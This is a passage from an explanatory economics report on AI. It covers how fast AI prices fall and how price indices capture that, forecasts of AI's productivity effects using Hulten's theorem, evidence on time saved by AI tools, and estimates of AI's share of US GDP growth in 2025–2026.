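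Epoch AI dealt with this by tracking the price of the cheapest model that reached a given score on a benchmark. The price per token fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. It fell 40-fold a year for GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions. The fastest declines were the most recent, so Epoch AI was unsure whether they would last.

Prices per token don't reflect how many tokens a model uses. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) multiplied each model's price by the tokens it needed to complete a whole benchmark. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell about 5-fold to 10-fold a year. The estimate is reasonably firm for science and mathematics questions. For software engineering, it is based on 13 data points, and its confidence interval includes the possibility that the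 cost did not fall.

During the same period, the cost of running the *best* model on these benchmarks rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues explain that if inference (running a trained model) becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much of it, the best result costs ten times as much. A customer who always wants the best may therefore spend more every year, even though customers satisfied with last year's quality save a lot of money. Epoch AI expects the high cost of new capabilities to be less of a lasting burden than it first appears, because that cost soon falls sharply.

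David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. The figure matches one in a study by Emberson and Roodman. According to Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), that study measures the cost of completing tasks across different models and settings since 2023.

Zhu's own estimate is far lower. He collected the posted prices of hundreds of models from January 2025 to July 2026 and estimated how price varied with capability. Holding capability constant, the price per token fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The average posted price rose by about 7% a year. The whole decline came from new models that were more capable than older ones but cost about the same.

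Part of the gap arises because Zhu averages over the whole market, whereas Epoch AI and Gundlach and colleagues track its cheapest models. But even the price of the cheapest model in the upper half of Zhu's January 2025 capability range fell only about 37% a year. The difficulty of the task also matters. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of achieving the highest scores on the science questions fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of achieving the lowest fell only 1.7-fold, or about 41%. The largest declines are in the cost of abilities that only the best models had a short time before.

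Zhu could not establish that the price per *completed task* fell at all after adjusting for capability. This doesn't refute the 13-fold estimate, because his token counts covered only 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier in Emberson and Roodman's data. The counts also all came from the summer of 2026, so he had to assume that each model had used the same number of tokens in earlier months.

Official statistics can miss these price declines. Statisticians need a price index to convert spending into real output, and they usually build it by tracking the price of each existing product from month to month. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics prices software this way in its consumer price index. Zhu found that this method would have recorded a fall of only 7% a year in AI prices, because AI companies rarely cut the price of a model they already sell and instead release a better one at a similar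 price. If spending on AI doubles in a year, a 7% price decline implies that customers bought 2.2 times as much AI, while a 40% decline implies 3.3 times as much.

### Haircuts and AI tasks

Even if statisticians knew every price, they would have to decide how to combine very different goods into one number. Suppose an economy produces only haircuts and AI tasks, and households buy all of them. At first it produces 100 haircuts at $1 each and one AI task at $10. Later it still produces 100 haircuts at $1 each, and 100 AI tasks at 10 cents each.

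Households spend $10 on AI whether a task costs $10 or $0.10, so AI revenue doesn't change, but they are better off at the lower price. Suppose the number of tasks they buy equals 10 divided by the price. The gain in consumer surplus is then the area to the left of the demand curve between the two prices, ∫ (10/p) dp from 0.10 to 10, which is 10 × ln(100), or about $46.

The growth of real output depends on the prices:

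- At the old prices, output rises from $110 to $1,100 (100 haircuts at $1 and 100 AI tasks at $10), so it grows 10-fold.
- At the new prices, output rises from $100.10 to $110, so it grows by 10%.

Both calculations use the same quantities. At the new prices, an AI task is worth a tenth of a haircut, so 99 more tasks add little. Each additional task is worth ten haircuts at the old prices, which is far too much, because nobody would have bought 100 tasks at $10.

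A *Fisher index* is a compromise between the two. It multiplies the two growth factors and takes the square root, so output grows by a factor of √(10 × 1.10) ≈ 3.3.

The gap between old and new prices is smaller over shorter periods, so statisticians can also *chain* the index, comparing each period only with the one before it and multiplying the results. Say the price falls from $10 to $1 in the first year, when households buy 10 tasks, and from $1 to 10 cents in the second. The Fisher index gives growth of about 41% in each year, so the chained result is 1.41 × 1.41, or roughly 2. Dividing the same price fall into ten equal steps gives 1.54, and the result approaches 1.52 as the steps get smaller.

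The limit is 1.52 because AI always accounts for one-eleventh of spending ($10 out of $110). In a chained index, each 1% increase in AI tasks therefore raises output by one-eleventh of 1%, and a 100-fold increase raises it by a factor of 100^(1/11) ≈ 1.52.

This number also agrees with the consumer surplus. The $46 gain divided by the $110 of spending is 0.42, which is the natural logarithm of 1.52. Real GDP can capture the gain from a falling price even though revenue stays flat, as long as statisticians observe the whole decline. If the decline came entirely through new models and they compared only the prices of existing ones, they would see $10 of AI spending at an unchanged price and record no growth.

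### Wentworth's argument

*What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (Wentworth, 2021) used a similar example, with apples and brass, to argue that real GDP almost ignores technological revolutions. Official figures show that US real GDP has grown about sixfold since 1960, but Wentworth guessed that the equivalent of his laptop, smartphone or internet connection would have cost at least a hundred times an average annual income in 1960, if anyone could have made it at all. He reasoned that output measured at 1960 prices must have grown by a factor of hundreds.

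His explanation was that statisticians value past output at recent prices. The price of a transistor has fallen by a factor of perhaps a trillion, so at recent prices all the transistors made in 1960 were worth almost nothing, and the enormous growth in transistor output since then hardly counts. Housing, which has not become much cheaper, counts for a lot. He concluded that real GDP mostly measures growth in whatever technology has changed least, and that its smooth path is almost no evidence of whether technology advances smoothly.

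One objection is that the sixfold figure doesn't use recent prices. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis switched to chained prices in 1996, and a reader pointed out that nearly all the rich countries in the OECD have since done the same. A chained index weights the growth of computing in the 1980s by what people spent on computers then, however cheap computers are today.

Wentworth replied that he had already experimented with chained prices and that the lesson for long-run growth was much the same. When one industry advances very fast, he wrote, chained GDP grows well for a few years, but the industry's prices eventually fall so far that it stops contributing to measured growth.

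Whether this happens depends on demand. In the haircut example, households buy so many more tasks that AI keeps its share of spending, and its contribution to growth does not fade. If they instead bought only 10 tasks when the price reached 10 cents, their spending on AI would fall from $10 to $1. If this hundredfold price drop happened at a steady rate over ten years, and demand responded equally to each step, chained output would grow by about 1.9% in the first year but only about 0.3% in the tenth. Total growth over the ten years would be 9%.

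Wentworth is therefore right that a chained index can show modest growth during a technological revolution. In the original example, a 100-fold increase in AI tasks raises chained output by only 52%, much closer to the 10% at new prices than to the 10-fold growth at old prices. But a huge, sudden jump in AI would be visible in an annual chained index, contrary to his claim that real GDP would look smooth because statisticians would use the prices from after the jump. If the price of an AI task fell from $10 to 10 cents within a single year, the index would show output more than tripling that year, and later changes of base year would not erase the increase.

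In an update, Wentworth accepted that 1960 prices are no better a measure of well-being, since price is a poor guide to value. He still thought those prices showed how strange the present would look to someone from 1960.

### When the gains appear to arrive

The choice of prices also changes when growth seems to happen. Suppose the price of an AI task falls from $10 to 10 cents at a steady 37% a year over ten years, and households always spend $10 on AI. Nothing speeds up or slows down, but the measures look very different:

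| Measure | First year | Tenth year | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI revenue | no change | no change | no change |
| Consumer surplus | +$4.60 | +$4.60 | +$46 |
| Real output at first-year prices | +5% | +50% | 10-fold |
| Real output at last-year prices | +0.1% | +3.5% | +10% |
| Real output, chained every year | +4.4% | +4.4% | 1.54-fold |

(The first- and last-year prices are $10 and 10 cents.)

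With either set of fixed prices, about three-quarters of the increase in output comes in the last three years, because a steady percentage increase adds more tasks each year than the last and fixed prices give every task the same weight. At first-year prices, growth accelerates over the ten years and reaches 50% in the tenth. If the statistical agency then moved its base year to the end of the period, measured growth in the tenth year would fall to 3.5%.

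The chained index and consumer surplus both grow steadily, as the technology did. But sudden price drops make the gains in a chained index look larger and more concentrated. If the whole decline came in two tenfold drops five years apart, the index would rise by 41% in each of those two years and stay flat in the rest. Measured output would end up at 2 times its original level instead of 1.54 times, even though the economy would have reached the same place.

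AI prices seem to fall in jumps. Zhu found that half of the total decline in his main index came in February and September 2025, as models such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-5 nano entered the data. From January to July 2026, the index did not fall. The index tracks posted prices, so customers may have benefited more gradually if they took months to switch.

### Trammell's critique

Chained prices work well in the haircut example partly because households always spend the same share of their money on AI. Trammell (2026) argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that when spending shares shift, real GDP can stop reflecting how well off people are, even if statisticians measure every price and quantity perfectly.

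A chained index measures growth in real consumption as g = Σσᵢgᵢ, where σᵢ is good i's share of spending and gᵢ is the growth rate of its quantity. This tracks well-being if everyone has the same tastes and those tastes are *homothetic*, meaning that people with twice the money would buy twice as much of everything. But as people get richer, they spend a smaller share of their money on basic food and a larger share on other things.

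In one of Trammell's examples, an economy produces only food, and output grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet. People enjoy the music and eat as much as they would have anyway, but the number of performances grows by only 1% a year. As spending shifts towards music, real GDP growth falls from 5% towards 1%. People are better off than they would have been without the invention, but GDP ends up lower.

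If the quartets then disappeared, the economy would produce only food, and as much of it as if nobody had invented them, but its real GDP would be lower. Suppose quartets take half of all spending for the last five years of a decade. Food output rises by 63% over the ten years with or without them. The chained index rises by 63% without quartets but by only about 48% with them, and their disappearance would lower it further. Real GDP therefore depends on an economy's history as well as on what it now produces.

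A standard index also misses any price decline that happened before a product went on sale, a more familiar problem that Trammell considers fixable in principle. Suppose households in the haircut economy first spend all $110 on haircuts, then switch $10 to AI tasks when these first go on sale at 10 cents each. Total spending and the price of a haircut are unchanged, and the AI tasks have no earlier price to compare, so the index would show no growth. Surveys like those of Brynjolfsson and colleagues could fill this gap by estimating how much people value the new product, but they would not remove the dependence on the route, which comes from people's tastes rather than from missing data.

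Trammell also describes an economy in which every good eventually becomes free and unlimited. Real GDP in this economy grows at a constant rate forever, because spending always moves to goods that are still scarce. For example, digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* are already free and unlimited, so readers spend their money on new books. AI may follow a similar pattern if customers keep moving their spending to the newest models as older abilities become almost free.

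These examples show what could happen, but they don't measure how large the distortion has been. Trammell believes that the link between GDP growth and prosperity is weak across possible futures over 20 years or more, but he doesn't try to estimate it. He accepts that GDP is a good guide in many other comparisons. People in countries with higher GDP are nearly always better off, and people within a country are usually better off in years when its GDP is higher.

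Going back to fixed prices would not solve the problem. Trammell points out that if someone turned the oceans into orange juice, output at last year's prices would rise enormously, but people would mostly have a lot of free orange juice. He suggests choosing a different measure for each question, such as energy use to track how fast humanity is consuming physical resources. He tentatively accepts that real GDP growth might be a reasonable guide to how fast the world *feels* as if it is changing, because what people spend money on is roughly what they pay attention to.

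## How does time saved on tasks become national productivity?

Economists usually forecast AI's effect on a country's productivity by scaling up the savings it brings on individual tasks. They do this with a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Suppose a task accounts for 5% of an economy's spending and AI makes it 20% cheaper. The economy can now produce everything it produced before for 1% less. If the freed labour and equipment go into other work of equal value, output rises by about 1%. The gains from different tasks add up:

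TFP gain ≈ sum over all tasks of (share of GDP × percentage fall in cost)

By Hulten's theorem, the gain in national productivity equals the share of GDP in the affected tasks times the average cost saving on them. The theorem is popular because it needs little information. To a first approximation, it doesn't matter which industries use AI, or whether AI replaces workers or helps them. But the theorem assumes that the changes are small, that the economy already uses its resources efficiently, and that nothing AI frees up goes to waste. If a consultancy replaces its bookkeeping agency with AI, for example, the theorem assumes that the bookkeeper finds another job that is just as productive.

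### The same formula, ten times the gain

Acemoglu (2025) applied the theorem to AI in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, first circulated in 2024. He estimated that over ten years AI would affect tasks worth about 4.6% of GDP and cut their cost by about 14.4%. The TFP gain is 0.046 × 0.144, or 0.66% over the decade, less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used the same formula and got 6.8%.

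Each of Acemoglu's two numbers is the product of two others. The inputs below come from the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online tool that lets people enter their own values.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks that AI could help with | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks where AI is worth its cost | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
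| Saving on labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of the cost of these tasks | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

The first input contributes most to the tenfold gap, though no single input explains all of it. Acemoglu's 20% is close to the result of a 2023 study that estimated which job tasks a language model could speed up substantially. Aghion and Bunel's 60% comes from a study of the *abilities* that jobs require. That study counts tasks rather than GDP, so Aghion and Bunel had to assume that the exposed tasks are not concentrated in a few sectors. AI can also have an ability that a job requires and still be of little use in that job, so 60% is probably too high for the AI of 2024, though it may not be for the AI of 2034. If they had used 20% and kept their other inputs, their estimate would have been 2.3%.

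The 23% comes from a study that estimated how often US firms would find computer vision cheaper than human labour at current costs. Acemoglu applied this share to AI in general and held it fixed for ten years. Aghion and Bunel assumed that computing costs would fall by 22% a year, which raises the share to about 50% after a decade. If costs fell by 50% a year, the share would reach 80%. Some estimates suggest AI is getting cheaper far faster than 22% a year, so Aghion and Bunel's 50% share may be too low. But firms also have to connect AI to their systems and check its work, and those costs don't fall nearly as fast as the price of a token.

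Aghion and Bunel may also overestimate the productivity gain because they assign the same 40% saving to every task, including those where AI has only just become worthwhile. If a worker does a task for $10 and AI can do it for $9.99, a firm that switches saves one cent. The saving becomes large only if AI keeps getting cheaper.

The 27% and 40% savings are averages from the same small set of experiments. AI brought gains of 40% for writing, 56% for programming, and, for customer service, 14% in the first month and about 25% later. Acemoglu left out programming because the experiment tested a very narrow task, so he averaged 40% and 14% to get 27%. Aghion and Bunel included programming and used the later figure for customer service, which gives an average of about 40%.

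Their full range runs from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, with Acemoglu's estimate at the bottom. The range is wide because the formula multiplies four uncertain numbers. If each is 1.8 times its true value, the result is more than ten times too high.

### Large changes

The theorem can be badly wrong when AI makes a task very much cheaper. Suppose a task accounts for 10% of all costs and its price falls to a tenth of what it was. If the task keeps its 10% share of spending all the way down, output rises by 26%. But the share is likely to change, and the result depends on how readily people use more of the cheap task in place of other things:

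| How easily the cheap task replaces others | Gain in output |
|---|---|
| Not at all (elasticity of substitution 0) | 10% |
| With difficulty (0.5) | 15% |
| Enough to keep its share of spending (1) | 26% |
| Easily (2) | 90% |

In the first row, every product needs a fixed amount of each task. Even if the task became free, the other 90% of costs would remain, so output could rise by at most 11%. If the task's price fell by only 10%, the gain would be about 1% in all four rows, which is why the theorem needs no term for substitution when changes are small.

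*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's own research institute, uses an elasticity of 0.5. It doesn't say which of its three scenarios is most likely. The TFP gains in the table come from Hulten's formula.

| Scenario for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
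| How often people or firms use AI for them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Fall in cost when they do | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| TFP gain | 0.7% | 3.2% | 14.4% |
| GDP gain | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32% |

In the substantial scenario, the exact solution gives a TFP gain of 2.9%, so the formula is only slightly off. The choice of scenario changes the result far more than the approximation does. GDP rises by more than twice as much as TFP because AI also leads firms to invest in more equipment.

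### Work that nobody did before

The theorem weights each task by what people already spend on it, so a task that nobody performs has no weight. One of the world's largest cross-border online retailers unintentionally tested how much this matters when it ran randomised trials of generative AI in seven parts of its business between September 2023 and June 2024. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyses these trials. In each trial, some customers (or, in one case, products) got the AI version and others didn't, while prices and the retailer's other inputs stayed the same.

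A chatbot that answered customers' questions before a purchase had the largest effect, raising sales by as much as 16.3%. Customers in the control group had no live help before buying, so the chatbot did work that nobody had been doing. In most of the other trials, AI competed with people or older software. Better handling of search queries and AI-written product descriptions typically raised sales by 2% to 3%, and AI had no detectable effect in advertising.

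The four uses of AI that raised sales were together worth about $5 per customer a year. Customers bought more often rather than spending more each time, and they did not return more products. This is a productivity gain for the retailer because it sold more with the same inputs.

The country's gain could be much smaller than the retailer's. A shopper who buys a lamp from this retailer might otherwise have bought one from a competitor, and the trials did not track purchases elsewhere. Fang and colleagues note that competition could offset the gains once the whole industry uses AI. The retailer's managers also picked the areas they thought most promising, so AI would probably do less for the average part of the business. One author worked for the retailer during the project, and two consulted for it.

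### A single improvement or a continuing one

Acemoglu's calculation and Aghion and Bunel's both treat AI as a one-time improvement, as most economists' forecasts do. In these forecasts, AI makes certain tasks cheaper by a certain amount, productivity rises to a new level as firms adopt it, and growth then returns to its old rate. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares this pattern to the light bulb, which made workplaces safer and easier to work in but added nothing more to growth once every workplace had one.

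They think generative AI is more than a light bulb, because it keeps improving, prompts other inventions and speeds up research. Hulten's theorem can account for the continuing improvement. Forecasters could reapply it every year with that year's tasks, savings and spending shares, much as a chained index does with prices. But they would first have to forecast what AI will be able to do.

Faster research is harder to include, because it changes the growth rate of technology instead of the cost of an existing task. Aghion and Bunel leave it out, so they say their estimate may be a lower bound. Korinek and colleagues include it and find a surprisingly small effect: even in their extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6% larger than it would be without AI. Their model assumes that AI helps research by making the economy richer, which increases research budgets. If GDP is 5% higher,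 for example, annual TFP growth rises from 1.00% to at most 1.05%. The model omits some ways research and automation could speed each other up, so they also regard this result as a lower bound.

Economists' forecasts are low even though economists expect AI to improve a lot. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, people with strong forecasting records and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, but GDP growth of only 2.5% a year, compared with about 2% in standard medium-run forecasts. When the researchers asked experts to assume that AI would surpass people at many cognitive and physical tasks, the growth forecast rose to only about 4%.

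The experts disagreed more about how highly capable AI would affect the economy than about how soon it would arrive. Economists gave exceptionally rapid progress a 14% chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary. So even economists who expect very capable AI often expect something to limit its economic effects. By comparison, growth reaches 15% a year in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, where AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030.

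### Do workers really save the time?

The experiments behind Acemoglu's estimate measured savings on assigned tasks or at a single firm. Surveys can show how much time workers across the economy think they save. In work published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis in 2025, Bick, Blandin and Deming asked US workers about the previous week. Those who used generative AI said it had saved them 5.4% of their working hours, or about two hours in a 40-hour week. Averaged over all workers, including non-users, the saving was 1.4% of hours.

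Acemoglu's first three inputs imply that AI will save about 1.2% of labour costs after ten years (0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27). US workers were already reporting slightly larger savings two years after ChatGPT's release. Either his estimate was too low or much of the reported saving was not real.

Workers may be poor judges of how much time they save. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in which software developers using AI believed they had finished their work 20% faster, when they had taken 19% longer. Quartz (2026) reports that METR later found some evidence of a speedup with newer tools but considered the signal unreliable. The original trial doesn't show how accurately office workers estimate the time they save on email, but it does show that people can misjudge whether AI speeds them up or slows them down, as well as by how much.

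To avoid relying on workers' memories, Anthropic had Claude read 100,000 conversations in 2025 and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The average estimate was about 90 minutes, and the estimated time saving was about 80%. From this, Anthropic calculated that current models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth over a decade. But the conversations don't show how long people later spent checking and correcting Claude's answers, and people bring Claude the tasks they expect it to do well. The 80% is therefore closer to the time saved on the part of the job that AI did than to the time saved on the whole job.

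Even if the 80% saving is right, the number of tasks AI affects matters more. An 80% saving on the tasks in Acemoglu's estimate, which make up 4.6% of the economy, would raise TFP by only about 2% over ten years (0.046 × 0.80 × 0.535). AI would have to affect a far larger share of the economy to come near Anthropic's figure.

Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 workers in Denmark, in 11 occupations where chatbots should be useful, and linked their answers to government records of earnings and hours. Users reported saving about 3% of their time on average. Yet chatbot use had no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 1%.

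The Danish data can't show whether AI raised productivity, though people sometimes cite them as evidence that it didn't. The consultancy's employee would have the same pay and *recorded* hours whether they spent the saved time on more client work or on longer breaks. The data do show that workers had gained little in pay by 2024, and they are evidence against large job losses or wage cuts among chatbot users. The study covers a period before coding agents came into wide use.

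### More code, few more releases

Software is the best place to trace time saved on a task through to the finished product, because developers leave a record of almost everything they do. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examines a company that publicly told its developers to double their output of pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. The developers reached that target after about nine months of using an AI coding tool.

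Most of the evidence suggests that the increase in pull requests was not an artefact of the target, even though any developer can double their count by splitting each pull request in half. The number of files changed per pull request did not fall, and lines changed per developer rose even faster than the number of pull requests. Output rose by only about 9% at the date of the mandate, and the larger gains began when each developer started using AI.

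Only part of the increase was productivity. Developers' active days rose from 14.1 to 15.2 a month, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. At April 2026 levels of AI use, pull requests were up about 1.8-fold, or closer to 1.7-fold after adjusting for the extra active days. Bug fixes rose 2.6-fold and new features 2.1-fold. Some of the extra fixes may have repaired mistakes in AI-written code, although developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a fix than with a feature.

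These numbers measure work only up to the pull request, while customers care about the finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed the gains further. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Tools that complete a line of code as the developer types raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the total gain to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%.

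The gains were much smaller for finished products. With all three kinds of tool, developers worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. IT Brew reports that the gains shrank even more sharply between code and releases for the interactive agents, which increased lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. Downloads did not rise to match the extra releases, according to MIT Sloan's article on the study, so many of the new releases may have attracted few users.

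Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop to human bottlenecks. To see how this could work, suppose that writing code takes 36% of the time needed for a release, and the rest is spent deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast (a 180% gain), a release that took 100 hours now takes 64 + 36/2.8, or about 77 hours. The developer can publish 30% more releases, which is what the study found. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the gain would be only 56% unless AI also sped up the other 64 hours of work.

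Putting the 180% into Hulten's formula would therefore vastly overstate the gain. Publishing 30% more releases in the same time means each one takes 23% less work, which is below the 27% saving Acemoglu assumed. But the effect on commits more than quadrupled from the first kind of tool to all three together, so a forecast that assumes the saving will stay at the level of the early tools will soon be out of date.

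The 30% may also be too low. Autonomous agents only became widely available in mid-2025, and code written today may not ship for weeks or months, so some of their effect may not have appeared yet. The study also covers public projects and app stores but not the software that companies write for their own use, which is a large part of the industry. For example, a bank may improve its fraud detection every week without ever publishing a release.

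### Savings that don't become profits

Higher profits can be a sign that AI has made a firm more productive. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, 37% of firms reported any effect of AI on their earnings before interest and taxes, the same as a year earlier. Over that year, the share of firms with revenue above $1 billion that were expanding their use of agents rose from 27% to 40%. An earlier McKinsey survey, which Baily and colleagues cite, found that 80% of respondents saw no tangible effect on company-wide earnings from generative AI. That survey's question was stricter and covered only generative AI, so the two results don't show that the share of firms seeing an effect rose from 20% to 37%.

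The flat 37% suggests that many firms are spending more on agents without a return so far. Some may have to reorganise their work before AI pays off, a process that took factories decades with electricity. But the survey counts firms rather than dollars, so a firm whose AI savings grew from $1 million to $50 million would count once in both years.

Profits can also stay flat while productivity rises. Suppose every consultancy in a city uses AI to cut the cost of a market report from $1,000 to $900. One lowers its price by $100 to win customers, and the others have to follow. Each consultancy then earns the same profit per report as before, and might truthfully tell McKinsey that AI has had no effect on its earnings. But its customers save $100 on every report, and national productivity has risen.

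## Is AI visible in national economic statistics yet?

AI can raise a country's GDP when companies build it and when people use it. Spending on building it is easy to see in US statistics. Five large technology companies made $412 billion of capital investments in 2025, about 1.31% of US GDP, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026). Economists disagree about how much growth this produced, mostly because so much of the equipment was imported. Gains from using AI should appear as higher productivity. US productivity has been growing faster than in the 2010s, but there is little evidence so far that AI is the main reason.

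### From 92% to zero

Statisticians usually calculate GDP by adding up spending:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Statisticians subtract imports when calculating GDP because the other terms, such as investment, include foreign goods, which are not part of domestic output. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a US data centre, including $75 million on servers from Asia. Investment rises by $100 million, imports rise by $75 million, and GDP rises by the remaining $25 million. If the company builds an identical data centre the next year, it again adds $25 million to that year's GDP but nothing to growth, because spending is no higher than the year before.

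The estimates below of AI's share of US growth in 2025 come from four sources. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), gives their own estimate and cites one by Jason Furman of Harvard. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*, by Rubinton and Patro (2026), gives the St. Louis Fed's estimate. FXStreet's *US GDP* reports TD Securities' calculations, and the other estimates are from The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* (2026).

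| Estimate | Period in 2025 | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Furman | First half | 92% |
| St. Louis Fed | First nine months | 39% |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | First nine months | about 20% |
| Joseph Politano, an economic analyst | Full year | about 9% (0.2 of 2.2 percentage points) |
| TD Securities | Full year | about zero |
| Goldman Sachs | Full year | "basically zero" |

Furman's figure is so high mainly because it doesn't subtract imports. About three-quarters of the cost of an AI data centre goes on computer equipment, much of which American companies make in Asia. If AI investment adds 1 percentage point to growth before subtracting imports, and three-quarters of the extra spending goes abroad, only 0.25 points are left. With total growth of 2.2%, AI's share drops from 45% to 11%, close to Politano's estimate.

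The share also looks large in Furman's period because the economy grew slowly overall. GDP shrank at an annual rate of 0.6% in the first quarter of 2025 and grew at 3.8% in the second, an average of 1.6%. An investment boom that adds 1.5 percentage points would account for more than 90% of growth at that rate, but 35% at the third quarter's rate of 4.3%. Hannah Rubinton, who co-wrote the St. Louis Fed analysis, told The Spokesman-Review that companies had distorted growth early in the year by rushing to import goods before new tariffs took effect. This probably made AI look more important than it was.

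The estimates also count different things as AI. Furman counted all information processing equipment and software, which includes office laptops and payroll programs. The St. Louis Fed's total also includes data-centre construction and research and development, according to the Richmond Fed. Rubinton stands by the 39% but thinks it is probably the maximum, since not all of this spending was on AI.

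Carpinelli and colleagues subtracted imports of technology products from technology investment. This lowered the investment's contribution to growth in the first quarter from over 1 percentage point to almost 0.3. The net contribution was 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third. They put its average share of growth at around 20%, although their rounded figures imply about 15%. Consumer spending contributed far more in the second and third quarters, at 1.7 and 2.4 points.

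### Is zero too low?

Goldman Sachs's conclusion is roughly right as a description of the accounts, but some such estimates can understate AI's contribution. TD Securities estimated that AI reduced growth by about 0.6 percentage points in the fourth quarter of 2025, because AI investment added 0.7 points and imports of computers and semiconductors subtracted 1.3. Buying a foreign server should have no effect on GDP, because the investment and the import cancel. A negative total therefore suggests a mismatch between the investment and import figures, unless US production of this equipment fell.

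Timing is one likely cause. A server that arrives in December and goes into a data centre in February is an import in one quarter and fixed investment in the next. GDP is unaffected, because statisticians count the server as inventory in the meantime, but a calculation that compares only fixed investment with imports will show a loss followed by a gain. The import figures also include goods that aren't for AI, such as laptops for households and chips that American factories put into cars.

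The accounts may also treat some American work as foreign. Nvidia designs its chips in the US, but other companies make them in Asia. If a server enters the US at a price that includes Nvidia's profit, subtracting the full price as an import removes that profit from GDP, unless the accounts record Nvidia's design work as an export. Carpinelli and colleagues warn that the accounts may not fully record this export. Statisticians may also mistake some servers for parts that companies use up in production, which would leave those servers out of investment. The Overshoot's *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP* argues that official figures probably miss some of the largest companies' investment, but it estimates that GDP in the second quarter of 2025 was only 0.2% to 0.3% larger than if spending on data centres and related equipment had followed its earlier trend.

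Company spending totals can overstate domestic investment in AI, because they include data centres in other countries. Microsoft planned to invest about $80 billion in AI data centres in its 2025 financial year, but said only that more than half would be in the US.

All of these estimates are accounting exercises, so they don't show how the economy would have grown without AI. TD Securities estimates that fixed investment would have shrunk at a 1.3% rate in the fourth quarter of 2025 without the AI boom, instead of growing at 2.6%. But some of the builders and electricians working on data centres would have built something else.

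### The 2026 estimates

In August 2026 the consultancy Oxford Economics attributed about a third of US growth to AI. PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) lists three causes: technology companies' spending on computing, data-centre construction, and a rise in share prices that encouraged households to spend more. If someone's Nvidia shares double and they renovate their kitchen, this estimate can count the renovation as AI-driven growth. The estimates for 2025 exclude such spending, so they are not comparable with this one, and the one-third figure does not mean that AI's contribution jumped from zero in a year.

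Including share prices is reasonable when measuring how much the economy depends on enthusiasm about AI. But their contribution could reverse in a crash even if everyone kept using AI. Michael Feroli of JPMorgan Chase also objects that AI may be displacing other activity, so economists can't subtract AI's contribution and assume the rest of the economy would stay the same.

For the third quarter of 2026, the pattern was similar to that of late 2025. Menzie Chinn's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), on his economics blog Econbrowser, shows that the contributions of investment in computers and software and of imports of computers and semiconductors were about equal in size, so they roughly cancel. Russian analysts cited in Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* found that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points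 off growth. Kommersant concludes that AI investment is holding the US economy back, but this is a mistake because the 1.5 points count only the imports and not the investment.

Technology companies also got less equipment for each dollar they spent. Computer prices had fallen for decades, but they rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter, according to The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable*.

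Once a data centre is running, its sales to households and foreign companies add to GDP directly. When OpenAI rents computers to train a new model, the cost can also count as investment in research, before any customer has used the model.

Carpinelli and colleagues expect these sales to add about as much to GDP as building the data centers does. In their example, a rack of AI chips costs about $4.5 million, including its share of the building. It rents for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year and costs $0.2 million a year to operate, so it would pay for itself within nine months. This assumes that customers rent the rack all year at the advertised price, although large customers often negotiate discounts. The forecast also assumes that a large share of AI services goes to final users. If most of it goes to US businesses instead, the effect on GDP depends on whether AI makes those businesses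 more productive.

### How many firms use AI

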